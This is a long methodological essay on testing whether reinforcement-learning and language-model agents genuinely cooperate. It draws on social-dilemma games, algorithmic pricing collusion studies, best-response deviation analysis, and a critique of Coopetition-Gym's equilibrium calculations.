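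Their second game, Wolfpack, rewards cooperation more directly. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which can be larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when this group bonus or the distance was larger.

In both games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily. In Gathering, this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a researcher can't assume that longer horizons have the same effect in every environment.

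### Recovery without restraint

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained independent deep Q-learners on a game like Harvest. Agents could again use a beam, and each hit removed the target for 25 steps.

At first the agents moved randomly and left plenty of apples to regrow. As they became better at harvesting, they stripped the map of apples. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving randomly. After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

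The agents had learned to shoot each other, although the group's total alone might suggest that they had learned restraint. Shooting put more agents out of the game at any time, which left fewer to pick apples and let the trees recover. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam and trained the agents again, the harvest was much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes sustainability in Harvest to the exclusion of competitors.

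Excluding others can also make restraint the selfish choice. An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, since it would get all the apples it left behind. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent kept the others out of a small territory and harvested it sustainably. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map and earned less.

### Selfish learners in Harvest and Clean Up

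More recent results suggest that ordinary selfish learners rarely solve either game. Besides earning nothing in Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' private-reward agents did badly in Harvest:

| Version of Harvest | Private reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open map | 67 | 420 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 342 |

The shared policy network does not seem to explain these failures, because Guo and colleagues report essentially the same learning curves when each agent has its own network. Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents, which used an older actor-critic method, also failed in both games. If agents with private rewards did cooperate in the same versions of these games, it would be hard to argue that the environment had made cooperation easy.

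The same is not true of every environment in *SocialJax*. In Coop Mining, an agent gets a reward of 8 for mining gold with one to three others and only 1 for mining iron alone. If a neighbour has just started on a piece of gold, joining in is the selfish choice. Private-reward agents earned 61% as much as common-reward agents in this environment, but that doesn't necessarily show partial cooperation.

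### Partners that cannot reciprocate

One direct test of whether the environment rewards cooperation is to train one agent against partners that never respond to what it does. As Garrido-Merchán notes, a learner with frozen partners faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so what it learns should be close to its best response to them.

The partner's choices must not depend on the agent's behaviour. Freezing the partner's policy does not ensure this. A frozen tit-for-tat policy still rewards giving and punishes keeping, so a selfish agent would learn to give.

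Suppose Rose gives her cap with probability q in every round, whatever Bill does. Bill then averages 3q if he gives and 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q if he keeps. Keeping is better by 1 for every value of q and every discount factor, so Bill's agent should learn to keep.

At the pond, by contrast, the best response to a partner that always takes one fish is to take one too, so a patient agent should learn to do so even though its partner would never punish greed. If the partner always takes two, which empties the pond, the agent earns 1 by taking one fish and 2 by taking two, so it should learn to take two. Over its whole length, the pond game is therefore a Stag Hunt.

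The pond also shows why researchers should test agents with both cooperative and uncooperative partners. An experiment with only greedy partners would have found no restraint and missed that the environment can reward it. In Chicken, an experiment with only cooperative partners would have the same problem, because cooperating earns more than defecting only against a defector.

If an agent still cooperates with partners that cannot reciprocate, the environment probably rewards cooperation directly. The agent may also have failed to learn how to defect, so the researcher should write a simple defecting policy by hand and check that it gets less reward than the agent does against the same partners. Another possibility is that information about other agents' rewards leaked to the agent during training. Mohamed and colleagues' lever game is a useful control for this because pulling the lever rewards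 only other agents, so a supposedly selfish agent that learned to pull it would suggest a leak.

On a map, even a partner with a fixed policy may react when the agent blocks its path or takes an apple. One remedy is to make the agent invisible to its partners. They will still respond to missing apples, but they can no longer see what the agent does and reward or punish it accordingly.

Guo, Fang and colleagues ran a looser version of this test. They put one Claude Opus 5.5 agent in a team with four other language models, which adapted during play but mostly did not return its cooperation. These models played five rounds on the same map and kept notes between rounds, but were not trained on the game.

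In the Harvest game, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it noticed that its rivals took them. It wrote in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." In a team of five Claude agents, restraint had kept the orchard productive for much longer, so Claude's restraint depended on how the other agents behaved.

In the Clean Up game, Claude kept cleaning while two of its partners almost stopped, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Guo, Fang and colleagues conclude that Claude sustained the orchard at a cost to its own interest. Claude did earn less than it did in a team of Claude agents, but the paper's Schelling diagram suggests that an agent surrounded by defectors does better by cleaning than by giving up, because otherwise no apples grow. Given its partners, cleaning may therefore have been in Claude's own interest. The diagram came from a different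 model and the experiment used only three seeds, so the evidence does not settle whether it was.

### Changing the environment

Researchers can also remove the features that might reward cooperation and train the agents again. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, an agent can give up 1 point of reward to make another agent lose 50. An apple is worth only 1 point, so if picking it brings more than a 2% chance of this penalty, a selfish agent does better to leave it.

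Whether fines count as evidence against learned cooperation depends on who decides to impose them. If the environment issues them automatically, they are part of the payoffs. If the agents learn to fine those who take too much, the punishment may be part of a cooperative strategy, much like cutting prices after a rival does. Removing the fines tests whether cooperation depends on them, but the researcher still has to look at who fined whom and when.

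Trust and reputation can have the same effect. Suppose that each time Bill gives his cap, the environment adds a trust bonus b to his payoff in the next round. Giving lowers his payoff by 1 in the current round and adds a bonus worth γb after discounting. At γ = 0.9, he should give whenever b is more than about 1.11, even if Rose always keeps. Setting b to zero restores the original dilemma. The agents should then train from scratch, because a policy learned with the bonus may keep giving after the bonus is removed.

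Varying scarcity, as in Gathering, is another useful check. If cooperation disappears as soon as apples become scarce, the original environment may have contained little conflict. But scarcity can also make a real dilemma harder, so the researcher should redraw the Schelling diagram at each level of scarcity.

Changes to the horizon are harder to interpret. With a partner that always takes one fish, restraint at the pond is worthwhile when 1/(1 − γ) is at least 2, so cooperation should appear once γ reaches 1/2. Tit-for-tat in the cap game produces a similar pattern with a threshold of 1/3. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases from a graph of cooperation against γ, but they could by testing the agents with unresponsive partners. The pond agent would still show restraint above its threshold, while the cap agent would keep its cap at every γ.

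### High payoffs without cooperation

Even in a real dilemma, agents can earn more than the stage game's Nash equilibrium payoff without cooperating in any useful sense. The table shows four patterns of play in the cap game, first with the usual temptation payoff of 4 and then with 7. Bill's average is listed first.

| Pattern | Payoffs when T = 4 | Pair's average | Payoffs when T = 7 | Pair's average |
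|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always give | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Bill always keeps, Rose always gives | 4, 0 | 2 | 7, 0 | 3.5 |
| They take turns giving | 2, 2 | 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Both give in one round and keep in the next | 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |

With T = 4, the last three patterns have the same average as random play, although in one of them Rose gets nothing and would do better by always keeping her cap.

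With T = 7, the total is even more misleading. Taking turns may well be the most cooperative thing the agents can do, but it earns the same total as one agent always exploiting the other. The condition 2R > T + S excludes such games. Hughes and colleagues' definition for larger groups has no equivalent condition, so a game can qualify as a social dilemma even if exploitation produces more in total than universal cooperation.

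Agents can also wait until near the end of a game to defect. Suppose Bill and Rose both give for 90 rounds of a 100-round game, and Bill then keeps for the last ten while Rose continues to give. He averages 3.1 and she averages 2.7. Their joint index is 0.95, which looks like almost perfect cooperation, even though Bill defected as soon as he thought it was safe. A plot of cooperation by round would show the change.

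### Measuring who gains and who contributes

A study should report each agent's payoff as well as the total. For larger groups, many researchers summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. The coefficient is 0 when all returns are equal. If Bill earns 4 and Rose earns 0, the coefficient is (4 + 4)/(2 × 2 × 4) = 0.5, the maximum for two agents with no negative returns. Ten agents can reach 0.9, so values from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. The coefficient is also meaningless if large fines make the total return zero or negative.

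A low Gini coefficient does not prove cooperation, since two agents that always defect also earn equal payoffs. A high coefficient does not always mean exploitation either. In Clean Up, at least one agent has to leave the orchard to clean. Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five agents averse to earning more than others collected many apples when two of them did most of the cleaning. This kind of division of labour can benefit everyone, even if the cleaners earn less than the harvesters.

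To distinguish specialisation from free-riding, Guo, Fang and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. It is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does all the cleaning. In almost every team of identical models, this number fell over time. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 kept total cleaning high and maintained their returns, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and several other models cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

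Measures of behaviour can also mislead. In Harvest, Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map as a sign of restraint, but an agent that never moved would also score highly on this measure. On the open map, agents that they trained to put others' earnings first left about 38 apples, compared with 24 for common-reward agents, but earned only 255, compared with 420. Guo and colleagues explain that some agents left apples for others, but nobody picked them.

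### Does the behaviour depend on the partner?

Payoffs and totals leave out the order of events, so researchers should also publish the sequence of actions in each run. The sequence shows how often Bill gives after Rose has given and how often he gives after she has kept. If the two rates are the same, he is probably not responding to her last move, though he could still be responding to something earlier.

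A difference between the two rates does not prove that Bill is responding to Rose either. Suppose they take turns giving, so Bill always gives after Rose gave and keeps after she kept. He would produce this record by playing tit-for-tat, but also by giving in every second round regardless of what she did.

To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to make Rose give her cap in a round when she would normally keep it. If Bill plays tit-for-tat, he will give his cap in the next round, but if he is only following a schedule, he will keep it as he would have anyway.

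## Have the agents learned a strategy, or never tried a better one?

Forcing Rose to give her cap shows whether Bill responds to her moves, but not whether his response gives her a reason to cooperate. Two agents may cooperate in every round because an agent that defected would earn less reward overall, or because neither has discovered that it would earn more.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

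Researchers have studied this problem most closely in pricing agents. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if firms maintain them because rivals would punish a price cut. They call the collusion spurious if a firm could earn more by cutting its price but has not learned this.

How the agents explore can affect which kind they learn. In the simulations, two firms sold identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2. Some agents chose prices at random at first and then gradually stopped exploring. Others never chose at random but started with estimates for each price that were higher than any return they could earn. Each time such an agent tries a price, it lowers its estimate for that price until another looks better, so it goes on to try the other prices.

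Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Agents without memory cannot punish, so in equilibrium they charge the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Agents that explored at random almost always learned to charge this price, while those with high starting estimates settled on much higher prices. The same difference appeared among agents that remembered one period but cared almost entirely about immediate profit. With random exploration, prices rose only as the agents became more patient, and the most patient earned over 80% of the monopoly profit.

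A useful first check is therefore to take away the agents' memory or patience and retrain them. If prices stay high, punishment cannot be the reason. If prices fall, punishment may have kept them high, but researchers still have to check whether it was enough to make every price cut unprofitable.

### Why agents overlook a better price

Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action an agent has just taken. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared this rule with one that updates the estimates for all prices after every period, by working out what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. In their market, a product costs 2 to make, and every customer buys from the cheaper firm if its price is no more than 10. The agents had no memory and counted only immediate profit, so the Nash prices were 2.03 and 2.13.

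| Estimates updated each period | Final price in 100 runs | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | Median 8.34, lowest 5.06 | About 4,600 |
| All prices | 2.13 in every run | About 105 |

Suppose both firms charge 8 and split a total demand of 1, so each earns (8 − 2)/2 = 3. A firm that charged 7.90 would win the whole market and earn 5.90. But if it last tried 7.90 when its rival was charging less, it sold nothing, and its estimate for 7.90 may have fallen below 3. If so, the firm keeps charging 8 and never updates that estimate. The coupled agents described by Banchio and Mantegazza make a similar error, but theirs produces cycles instead of a fixed price.

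Random exploration should correct such errors, but studies disagree about how well it works. Asker and colleagues let their agents experiment for twice as long as they normally took to settle, with only limited success in lowering prices. Calvano and colleagues' randomly exploring agents learned to compete. Much of the difference probably comes from the agents' starting estimates, which were very high in Asker and colleagues' study. When Calvano and colleagues combined the two methods, prices came closer to cost the more the agents relied on random exploration.

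Giving the agents a little knowledge of economics helped more than having them experiment. Asker and colleagues built in the assumption that a firm sells no less when it lowers its price. A firm that sells half a unit at 8 can infer that it would sell at least half a unit at 7.90 and earn at least 2.95. If its estimate for 7.90 is below 2.95, it raises the estimate without trying the price.

When the agents remembered past prices and valued future profit, prices stayed above the Nash level even if the agents updated every estimate, though much lower than with the usual rule. Punishment can explain part of this gap. But Asker and colleagues also tested agents that could not respond to past prices, and concluded that a significant part of the gap had nothing to do with punishment.

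Exploration can also happen too early to be useful. In Calvano and colleagues' original pricing experiment, each entry in an agent's table received about 20 updates from random exploration. Both agents reduced their exploration on the same schedule, which implies that about half of one agent's random moves came when its rival was also choosing at random. The agent's estimates for rarely used prices therefore partly reflect how its rival behaved before the rival had learned anything.

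### How a high price locks in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners can get stuck at a high price in this way. Their firms have separate tables, remember the last period's prices and stop exploring at a fixed time. All of them charge the high price from then on if two conditions hold for each firm when exploration ends:

- The high price has the highest estimate, both in the current state and in the state that follows when every firm has charged the high price.
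- In that second state, no other price has an estimate above the return from everyone charging the high price forever.

Under the first condition, every firm chooses the high price. Each then updates only its estimate for that price, which moves towards the return from charging it forever. The second condition ensures that this estimate never drops below the estimates for the other prices, since those estimates no longer change. Neither condition requires that cutting the price be unprofitable.

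The theorem also applies to the cap game. Suppose Bill and Rose start with every estimate at zero, explore for two rounds and then always take the action with the higher estimate. While their estimates are equal, each is as likely to give as to keep, so the chance that both give in both rounds is at least 1/16. If they do, each has a positive estimate for giving after mutual giving, while the estimate for keeping is still zero. Both then give forever and never find out what keeping would earn. They can also get stuck in mutual defection if both keep in both rounds.

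Chica and colleagues prove that lock-in has a positive probability for any number of firms and prices, but they do not estimate how often it happens. Their lower bound covers only the case where every firm chooses the high price throughout exploration. With two firms and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625.

Firms can also meet the two conditions while knowing what a price cut would earn. With long exploration, the agents may have tried price cuts many times and been punished for them. Researchers have to examine the trained policies to find out which explanation applies.

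### What happens after a disturbance

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso, does this for 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. They trained each pair for two million periods in the market from Calvano and colleagues' original experiment, then froze the policies and ran a series of tests.

The agents' mean index of 0.668 is based on prices. If both firms charged the corresponding price of about 1.775, the profit index would be about 0.86. These agents therefore colluded about as much as the original ones, whose profit index was 0.85.

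The price-cut test gave the familiar result. After Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to cut its price for one period, the rival cut its price too in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, or 98.2% of the total, both agents then returned to their earlier prices or price cycle.

But a price increase had the same effect. When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level for one period, the rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and both then returned to their earlier prices. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already found that agents in this market respond to price increases with price wars. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also reports that, averaged over 80 runs, agents lowered their prices after a forced increase.

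Calvano and colleagues argue that such collusion can still be genuine, because grim trigger also punishes price increases. They admit it is puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error. One possible explanation is that the agents have no response specific to increases. In the original experiment, the agents' strategies, averaged across runs, set fairly competitive prices after almost any pair of prices, so any disturbance could lower prices for a while.

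The return to high prices also has a simple explanation. Two frozen policies determine the next pair of prices from the last pair, and only 225 pairs are possible, so play must end in a fixed pair or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents (89%), all 225 starting points led to the same fixed pair or cycle, so these agents would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

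As a control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the price-cut test on 1,024 pairs of untrained agents, whose tables were filled with random numbers. These agents returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained agents. The trained agents returned faster, in an average of five periods rather than 14, and usually to a higher price. But because untrained agents also returned so often, a return is weak evidence of a strategy.

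The cap game shows why a return says little about incentives. Suppose two agents play the same strategy at γ = 0.9, and an experimenter makes one of them defect once and then resume its strategy:

| Strategy of both agents | Does mutual cooperation return? | Change in return from defecting once | Gain from the best possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give | Yes, immediately | +1 | 10, or 33% |
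| Pavlov | Yes, after one round of mutual defection | −0.8 | None |
| Grim trigger | No | −17 | None |

Two agents that always give and two that play Pavlov both return to cooperation from every starting point, but only Pavlov deters defection. A pair that ends up in the same place wherever it starts may therefore still be punishing defection.

In another test, each trained agent faced a programmed partner that played grim trigger and started by cooperating. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut this partner and set off permanent competitive pricing. An agent with a general strategy for sustaining cooperation should have kept its price high. But the starting prices may have been unfamiliar to many of the agents, and they could not learn during the test, so we can't tell what they would have done after some experience with this partner.

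Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each agent's responses to its rival's prices with the most profitable response for a single period, and found an average correlation of only 0.18. This is weaker evidence, because a punishing strategy need not resemble a one-period best response. A grim-trigger agent, for example, charges the same low price after every deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing strategies by hand to check that the tables were large enough to hold them, and both worked.

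### Finding the best deviation

A more direct test is to calculate how much an agent could gain by deviating. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel showed that strategies can pass the usual price-cut test without being equilibria or punishment schemes. They concluded that researchers should check every possible deviation by one agent, and did so for a market with two prices. With 15 prices, there are far too many strategies to check one by one, but dynamic programming can find the best one without listing them all.

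For example, suppose the payoffs are the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0, and γ = 0.9. Bill always gives. Rose keeps after any round in which only Bill kept, and otherwise gives. Both therefore give in every round, and each has a return of 30.

Now hold Rose's policy fixed. Let A be the highest return Bill can get when she is about to give, and B the highest he can get when she is about to keep. Then

A = max(3 + 0.9A, 5 + 0.9B)

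B = max(0 + 0.9A, 1 + 0.9A)

In each line, the first option is for Bill to give and the second is to keep. When Rose is about to keep, Bill does better by keeping too, so B = 1 + 0.9A. Putting this into the first line gives A = 30 if he gives and A = 31.05 if he keeps, so his best plan is to keep in every round, which earns him 5 and 1 in alternate rounds.

A test with a single defection would miss this plan. If Bill keeps once and then goes back to giving, he earns 5 and then 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. He gains from defecting only if he also keeps while Rose is punishing him.

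Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the same kind of problem for the 225 states of the pricing game. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the agent that cut its price gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards. But the best plan would have increased an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

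Calvano and colleagues had reported an average gain of only 0.2%. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the original calculation changed one of the agent's moves and kept the rest of its policy the same. Bill, from the example above, would pass that check because defecting once from mutual cooperation lowers his return. His mistake is to give again after he has defected, a situation that never arises while both agents cooperate.

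Differences in training also explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule, under which training ends only once both agents' behaviour is stable. The average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often such agents reach an equilibrium, but the result suggests more training would not remove the gain entirely.

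These agents do not meet the strict definition of implicit cooperation because they failed to learn a more profitable way to play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the agents are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's expectations are correct for situations that arise but may be wrong for those that never do.

The calculation holds the partner's policy fixed. A partner that kept learning could make the deviation less profitable, so large gains do not show that a firm would profit by replacing its learning algorithm.

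### Agents that have never met

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched the frozen agents, most of the collusion disappeared. The index fell from 0.669 to an average of 0.134 over 2,000 random pairings, while random pricing would have scored about 0.5. Agents from pairs that had settled on the same price scored about the same, at 0.138, so disagreement over price was not the main problem.

Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn had run this test earlier, with 20 prices, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. Their rematched agents also priced close to the Nash level. The paper attributes the failure to overfitting, meaning that each agent had learned to respond to one rival's habits and could not apply what it had learned to another rival.

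Agents that fail to cooperate with a new partner may still have learned a cooperative strategy with their original one. In the cap game at γ = 0.9, two Pavlov agents can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and so can two grim-trigger agents. A Pavlov agent and a grim-trigger agent cooperate with each other only until one of them defects by accident. The grim-trigger agent then keeps in every later round, while the Pavlov agent alternates between giving and keeping and averages only 0.5 per round.

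The opposite mistake is also possible. Agents that always give would cooperate perfectly with agents from other runs, even though any of them could exploit this. Something similar may have happened in a second experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, in which each agent could see its own last price but not its rival's. For some settings, collusion now survived rematching, because the agents had learned simpler patterns that worked with other partners. But these agents could not see a rival's price cut in order to punish it, so the threat of punishment cannot explain why prices stayed high.

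Rematching shows whether cooperation depends on a particular partner, while the best-response gain shows whether either agent could earn more by changing its strategy. If two agents fail with strangers but neither could earn more by changing its strategy alone, they have a convention that works only between them. The agents in the 2026 study failed both tests. They had a shared habit, but in almost every pair at least one agent could have earned more by breaking it.

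Frozen agents also cannot adjust to a new partner, though a firm's pricing software might. In Calvano and colleagues' rematching experiment, the agents kept learning. Collusion at first fell about as much as it did between the frozen agents, but then recovered most of the way. It returned to its original level when the agents also resumed exploring.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found a similar recovery but consider it too slow to be practical in a real market. A firm would have to accept lower profits while its software learned. Even so, replacing one firm's algorithm might lower prices only temporarily.

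### The remaining case for punishment

In the original experiment, collusion almost disappeared when Calvano and colleagues made the agents less patient by lowering their discount factor, with the same learning and exploration settings. That would be hard to explain if agents kept prices high only because they never tried to undercut. The comparison is imperfect because the discount factor also affects how strongly new rewards change the estimates. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only a discount factor of 0.95, so their results do not explain the drop.

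The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Agents try many brief price cuts while exploring and learn that the rival's response makes them unprofitable. A profitable plan may require several unusual prices in a row, which random exploration rarely produces. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly describe the deterrence as incomplete, because it works against a one-period cut but not the best plan.

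They also found that agents colluded less when the same amount of training had to cover more prices. Dividing the price range into 200 prices instead of 15 lowered the mean index from 0.64 to 0.23. With 100 prices it was 0.24, which converts to a profit index of about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they trained their agents until the agents' behaviour was stable.

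All these tests used tabular agents. Neural networks may learn different strategies because they can apply what they have learned in one situation to similar ones, so their responses to unfamiliar prices may be less arbitrary. Banerjee tested deep Q-learning agents by moving a rival's price two steps on the price grid and holding it there for five periods. On average, the agents lowered their prices by 0.057 after a cut and raised them by 0.099 after an increase. This looks more like a strategy for protecting high prices than the tabular agents' response does, but the ready-made moves available to Banerjee's agents may explain some of it.

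These responses alone don't show that the networks are in equilibrium. The price-cut test in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* doesn't show this either, because a longer deviation might be profitable even if a single cut is not. Exact calculations are harder for agents that use continuous prices or long histories. Researchers can instead freeze one agent and train a new one against it. If the new agent earns more than the original partner did, a profitable deviation exists. If it earns less, it may have failed to find one, so several attempts with different algorithms would be more reliable.

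## Does a published claim of implicit cooperation pass these tests?

Coopetition-Gym, a collection of environments by Pant and Yu, is a good test case because it separates a game's payoffs from the rewards that train the agents. In management research, "coopetition" means that firms cooperate and compete at the same time, as when two rivals share a factory but sell competing televisions.

Most of the 20 environments have two to six agents. At every step, each agent chooses how much to contribute, from nothing to a fixed limit. Four environments model real cases, including the Renault–Nissan alliance and the volunteers who maintain the Apache web server.

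Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms under private, weighted and common reward, with seven seeds at first and at least three more in later extensions. Seven are independent learners, and the other nine share information between agents during training. For comparison, 101 fixed policies each contribute a constant share of the limit, from 0% to 100%. The training settings came mostly from the papers that introduced each algorithm and stayed the same in every environment, which avoids the bias of tuning agents until they cooperate.

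Pant and Yu report that independent learners keep cooperating where a simple analysis predicts free-riding, which they call implicit cooperation. They describe their findings as illustrative and leave the details to companion papers. In May 2026, Coopetition-Gym's *Benchmark Results* page still listed the full results as forthcoming, so the claim may rest on evidence that is not yet public.

### Which reward produced the cooperation?

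Pant and Yu say in describing their methods that the finding relies on several algorithms cooperating above the Nash level under private reward. But the evidence they present for the finding comes from weighted reward, and they attribute the cooperation to the partner payoffs in that reward, which are a shared signal.

The paper reports only a few returns under private reward and compares none of them with a Nash equilibrium. The most useful come from the Apache environment, where two algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3, averaged returns of about 210,000 after 600,000 training steps and about 643,000 after a million.

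An appendix reports an average return of 78,840 for the Nash reference policy across the five team-production environments, one of which is Apache. If none of the five returns was negative, the policy's return on Apache was at most 394,200, and the longer runs beat it. Those runs may be the best evidence for the claim. However, both algorithms train each agent's critic on all the agents' observations, so the agents are not independent learners. The result also depends on whether the Nash reference is correct.

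The main evidence concerns ISAC (independent soft actor-critic). Pant and Yu say it trains a separate policy and critic for each agent. They also say that it runs through a single-agent software library, and that the interface they recommend for such libraries combines all the agents' actions into one list. If ISAC used this interface directly, a single network would have controlled the whole team. The training code should show whether it did.

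### Recalculating the free-riding equilibrium

To say that agents cooperate above the Nash level, we need to know what that level is. In the simplest team-production environment, four agents each choose an effort aᵢ between 0 and 50. They split the team's output equally, and each pays for its own effort. If A is their total effort, agent i's payoff is

πᵢ = ¼ × 25A^0.7 − aᵢ

One more unit of effort costs an agent 1 and raises its share of the output by 4.375A^−0.3. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

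A = 4.375^(1/0.3) ≈ 137.

This is the total for the team. If the agents contribute equally, each contributes about 34, or 68% of the limit.

Pant and Yu present the same expression as each agent's effort and give its value as 3.53. Neither 137 nor 3.53 can be one agent's equilibrium effort. The first is above the limit of 50. If everyone contributed 3.53, one more unit of effort would add about 2 to an agent's payoff and subtract 1, so the agent would do better by contributing more.

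The formula comes from an earlier report by the same researchers, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026). The proof there starts with the correct equation for total effort but omits the division by the number of agents in the last step. The report also miscalculates 3.5^3.33 as 0.62 in a worked example about a team of six whose members can each contribute up to 10, which suggests severe free-riding. The correct value is about 65, more than the 60 that the whole team can contribute, so selfish members would all work at full effort and there would be no free-riding.

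Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0* page uses the same formula and constants but gives a third value for the equilibrium, 6.8, and a social optimum of 18.4. Neither number follows from the published payoffs. The group's total payoff keeps rising until everyone reaches the limit of 50.

The correction matters because Pant and Yu report that ISAC agents in the team-production environments settled at 35% to 45% cooperation. The table shows what these rates would mean in the four-agent environment if the software follows the published payoffs.

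| What all four agents do | Effort of each | Payoff of each per step | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the equilibrium that Pant and Yu print | 3.53 | 36 | −2.9 |
| Contribute 35% to 45% | 17.5 to 22.5 | 105 to 123 | −1.3 to −0.9 |
| Choose at random | 25 on average | 131 | −0.7 |
| Play the recalculated equilibrium | 34 | 161 | 0 |
| Contribute the maximum | 50 | 205 | 1 |

The agents' effort of 35% to 45% is less than selfish agents would contribute under the recalculated equilibrium, and they earn less than agents that choose at random. Their effort looks like substantial cooperation when compared with 3.53.

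Pant and Yu also argue that the moderate effort suggests cooperation, because simple reasoning would predict either no effort or full effort. But the recalculated equilibrium is itself moderate effort.

This does not hold in every environment. With six agents and the same constants, the equilibrium is about 6 each, or 12% of the limit, so an effort of 35% to 45% would be well above the equilibrium.

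The software may also calculate rewards differently from the published formula. Pant and Yu report a return of 90,548 for ISAC in the four-agent environment, but under the formula, four agents at full effort would together earn only about 82,000 over a 100-step episode. The reported return must therefore include something else, such as weighted partner payoffs or the bonus that one appendix describes for teams that contribute more than half of what they could. Nobody can tell whether these agents cooperated above the Nash level until Pant and Yu publish the exact payoffs and each agent's effort.

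### Beating the best constant action

The main evidence for the claim is that ISAC earned more than the best constant action in all five team-production environments:

| Environment | ISAC's return | Best constant action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 5,539,736 | 5,484,826 | +1.00% |
| Coalition formation | 424,560 | 421,152 | +0.81% |
| Loyalty team | 124,120 | 123,359 | +0.62% |
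| Public goods | 183,372 | 182,166 | +0.66% |
| Team production | 90,548 | 89,390 | +1.29% |

The differences are small, but Pant and Yu say that ISAC came out ahead with every seed in every environment, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that their figures for the reference policy, the best constant action, disagree. The returns in the table imply an average of 1,260,179, but an appendix gives 1,295,480, which would put ISAC 1.8% behind that policy.

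If ISAC did score higher, its agents must have gained by varying their effort. They could not gain this way under the published team payoff, which depends only on current effort and is highest for the group when everyone contributes 50. Some lasting state, such as trust or loyalty, would have to make the timing of effort matter.

An agent can time its contributions well without cooperating. Suppose effort builds trust and trust raises later payoffs. A purely self-interested agent would contribute a lot early on, then cut back near the end, when little time is left to benefit from more trust. This schedule could earn more than any constant action even if the agent never responded to what its partners did.

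The agents in this comparison were also trained on a weighted reward, so even a large advantage over the best constant action would not show what they would do if each learned only from its own payoff.

### How much of the return came from partner payoffs?

Pant and Yu also try to measure how much partner payoffs contribute to an algorithm's success. They subtract its return under private reward from its return under weighted reward, and divide the difference by the weighted return. The median result is 59.7% in the team-production environments and between 24% and 31% in the other three groups.

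This measure is misleading if the weighted return includes the partner payoffs themselves. Suppose four agents behave in exactly the same way under both rewards, each earning a payoff of 1, and the weighted reward gives each partner's payoff a weight of one half. The private return is 1 and the weighted return is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, so the measure is (2.5 − 1)/2.5 = 60%.

In general, n agents with equal payoffs and a weight of w produce a score of

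(n − 1)w / [1 + (n − 1)w]

without any change in behaviour. With w = ½, the score is 33% for two agents, 60% for four and 71% for six. The team-production environments have four to six agents, while many of the others have only two, so group size alone could explain much of the gap between 59.7% and the lower medians.

Pant and Yu also find that in team production the score grows with the number of agents, n, roughly as 1 − 1/n. The formula above gives exactly 1 − 1/n when w = 1, again with no change in the agents' behaviour.

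Scoring both sets of agents on the game's original payoffs, as in the reward ablation described earlier, would remove this problem.

### Did the agents face a dilemma?

Under the published payoffs, the four-agent environment contains only a mild dilemma. If the other three agents contribute 50 each, an agent earns 205 by doing the same and 208.5 by contributing nothing, so free-riding raises its payoff by less than 2%. If the others contribute nothing, it earns 47 by contributing 50 and 0 by contributing nothing, so cooperating alone is in its own interest, as in the game of Chicken.

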